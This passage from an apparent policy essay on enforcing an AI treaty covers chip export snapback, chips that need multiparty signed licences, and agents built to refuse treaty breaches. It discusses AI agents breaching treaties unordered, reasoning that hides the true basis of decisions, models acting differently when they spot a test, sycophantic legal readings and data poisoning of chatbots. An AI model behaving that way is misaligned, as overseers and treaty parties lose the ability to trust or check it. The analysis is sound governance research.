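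The European position seems stronger on the text, because the resolution required only a participant's notice and 30 days without a vote to continue sanctions relief. But no court ruled on this, and the Council cannot make Russia enforce sanctions that Russia considers void. The United States had tried the same mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, and most Council members held that it was no longer a participant. An AI treaty should therefore specify who may start the process, whether a state's own breaches affect its right to do so, and who decides if the parties disagree.

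Snapback also requires a benefit that the treaty can withdraw. If the United States relaxed its chip export controls on China as part of an AI agreement, the controls could return automatically 30 days after a notice of breach. That would put pressure on China but not on the United States, so China would want comparable leverage. The If Anyone Builds It draft cites the 2015 agreement as a precedent for monitored restrictions but does not include snapback.

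### Chips that need other parties' approval

Finke distinguishes ordinary enforcement, through sanctions or the Security Council, from proposals in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any party could then halt development by withholding its key. He hopes governments will build such infrastructure, but assumes in his analysis that they have not.

A chip of this kind might work as follows:

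1. The manufacturer builds in a secure component that can check the parties' digital signatures.
2. The chip runs at full speed only with a current licence, which states its permitted use and an expiry date.
3. The required parties sign each licence with secret keys that only they hold.
4. When the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new one.

Permission to run the chips lapses by itself, so nobody has to send a shutdown command that State B could block. Suppose licences last 14 days. If State A discovers the secret run on day 10 and refuses to renew them, the chips stop no later than day 24. By then the company will have used about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the cap. In the earlier example, even a fast court order did not arrive until day 52.

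The parties would have to decide how many signatures a licence needs. If ten parties must all sign, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly withholding its signature in a given round, the chips stop without good reason in about 18 per cent of rounds. If any seven signatures are enough, that almost never happens. But State A could then stop State B only if three other parties also withheld their signatures.

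The If Anyone Builds It draft proposes a less drastic control. Its agency could limit how fast chips exchange data, how many operations they perform or how precisely they calculate. Slowing the data exchange between chips could prevent a data centre from training a large new model while still letting it run finished ones.

These designs face serious practical objections. State B would physically hold the chips and would have laboratories and years to attack the secure component. Chips sold before the treaty would lack the component, so a hidden stock of them would escape control. A rival with a key could also misuse it during an unrelated dispute. China already worries about this. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features.

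States could still bring responsibility claims, but over different conduct. State A could complain that State B had removed the secure components or run unlicensed chips, and an altered chip would be good physical evidence. State B could complain that State A had withheld approval on grounds the treaty did not allow. State B's loss would be fairly easy to value: 30,000 chips idle for 14 days would cost about $20 million at $2 an hour each. Withholding approval as the treaty permits would not be a countermeasure, because State A would not be breaking any obligation.

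### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building the commitment into a government's own software, through AI agents that refuse to breach a designated treaty. It warns of "henchmen", agents loyal to a government but indifferent to the law. Such an agent might break a treaty without being ordered to, in order to help its government, and other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. The agent would also lack the scruples and fear of prosecution that sometimes restrain officials.

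Suppose an official in State B's defence ministry tells an agent to start a large training run. In the paper's simplest design, the agent would reason in writing before it acted:

1. It looks for treaty provisions that the task might breach, such as the compute cap.
2. It works out what the provision means here, for instance whether further training of an old model counts.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other relevant law or the rulings of a body named in the treaty.
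4. It estimates how likely a breach is and compares the result with the level of legal risk the parties have accepted.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.

The treaty would remain an agreement between states, and the agents would have to be designed to follow its text. Because agents can search very long documents, the parties could write rules for individual data centres or undersea cables. The paper concedes that governments may be unable to negotiate so much detail.

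If an agent breached the treaty anyway, State A could still bring a claim, provided the agent's conduct counted as State B's. The paper also considers using a non-binding text that agents would follow as if it were law. Such a text might be easier to agree on, but State A could not bring a claim for a breach because the text would create no obligation.

A capable agent might also reason that treaties bind states, not software. The paper proposes closing this loophole with a clause that names the models or individual agents covered.

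It is harder to know whether an agent really follows the treaty, because the reasoning it writes down may not be what produced its decision. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could describe the correct method for identifying customary law but, when pressed, turned out to have relied on a general literature search that included reports by non-profit groups. The paper suggests that parties might accept agents whose conclusions hold up under stress-testing, even if nobody can confirm how the agents reached them. That seems risky if an agent can tell an inspection from ordinary work, since some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

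Two honest agents could also disagree. Each government would want its own agents to choose the most favourable reading they could defend, and training that rewards pleasing the user could make them more likely to do so. Legal skill alone would not solve this problem, though it is improving. AI-written pleadings entered anonymously in a 2025 international law competition received average to superior marks, although their substantive analysis was weak. A joint tribunal whose interpretations bind every party's agents would be a better safeguard.

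Someone might also tamper with the sources an agent reads. International law allows an interpreter to consider how the parties have applied a treaty, so a state could flood the internet with false accounts of that practice. The paper cites the Pravda network, which published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. The parties could limit their agents to an authenticated archive, but they would have to agree on its contents.

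Despite these measures, State B could still use an agent it had not disclosed, pass the task to another ministry's ordinary agents, or have people do the work. The paper therefore considers covering every agent a state deploys, but the other parties would then need continuing access to check that the agents' configuration had not changed.

The proposal mostly leaves out companies' agents, although the paper mentions several ways to include them. A treaty could require domestic laws that bar companies from deploying non-compliant agents, or have treaty-following agents police the others. It could also make each state responsible for violations by any agent operating from its territory, which goes beyond the general law.
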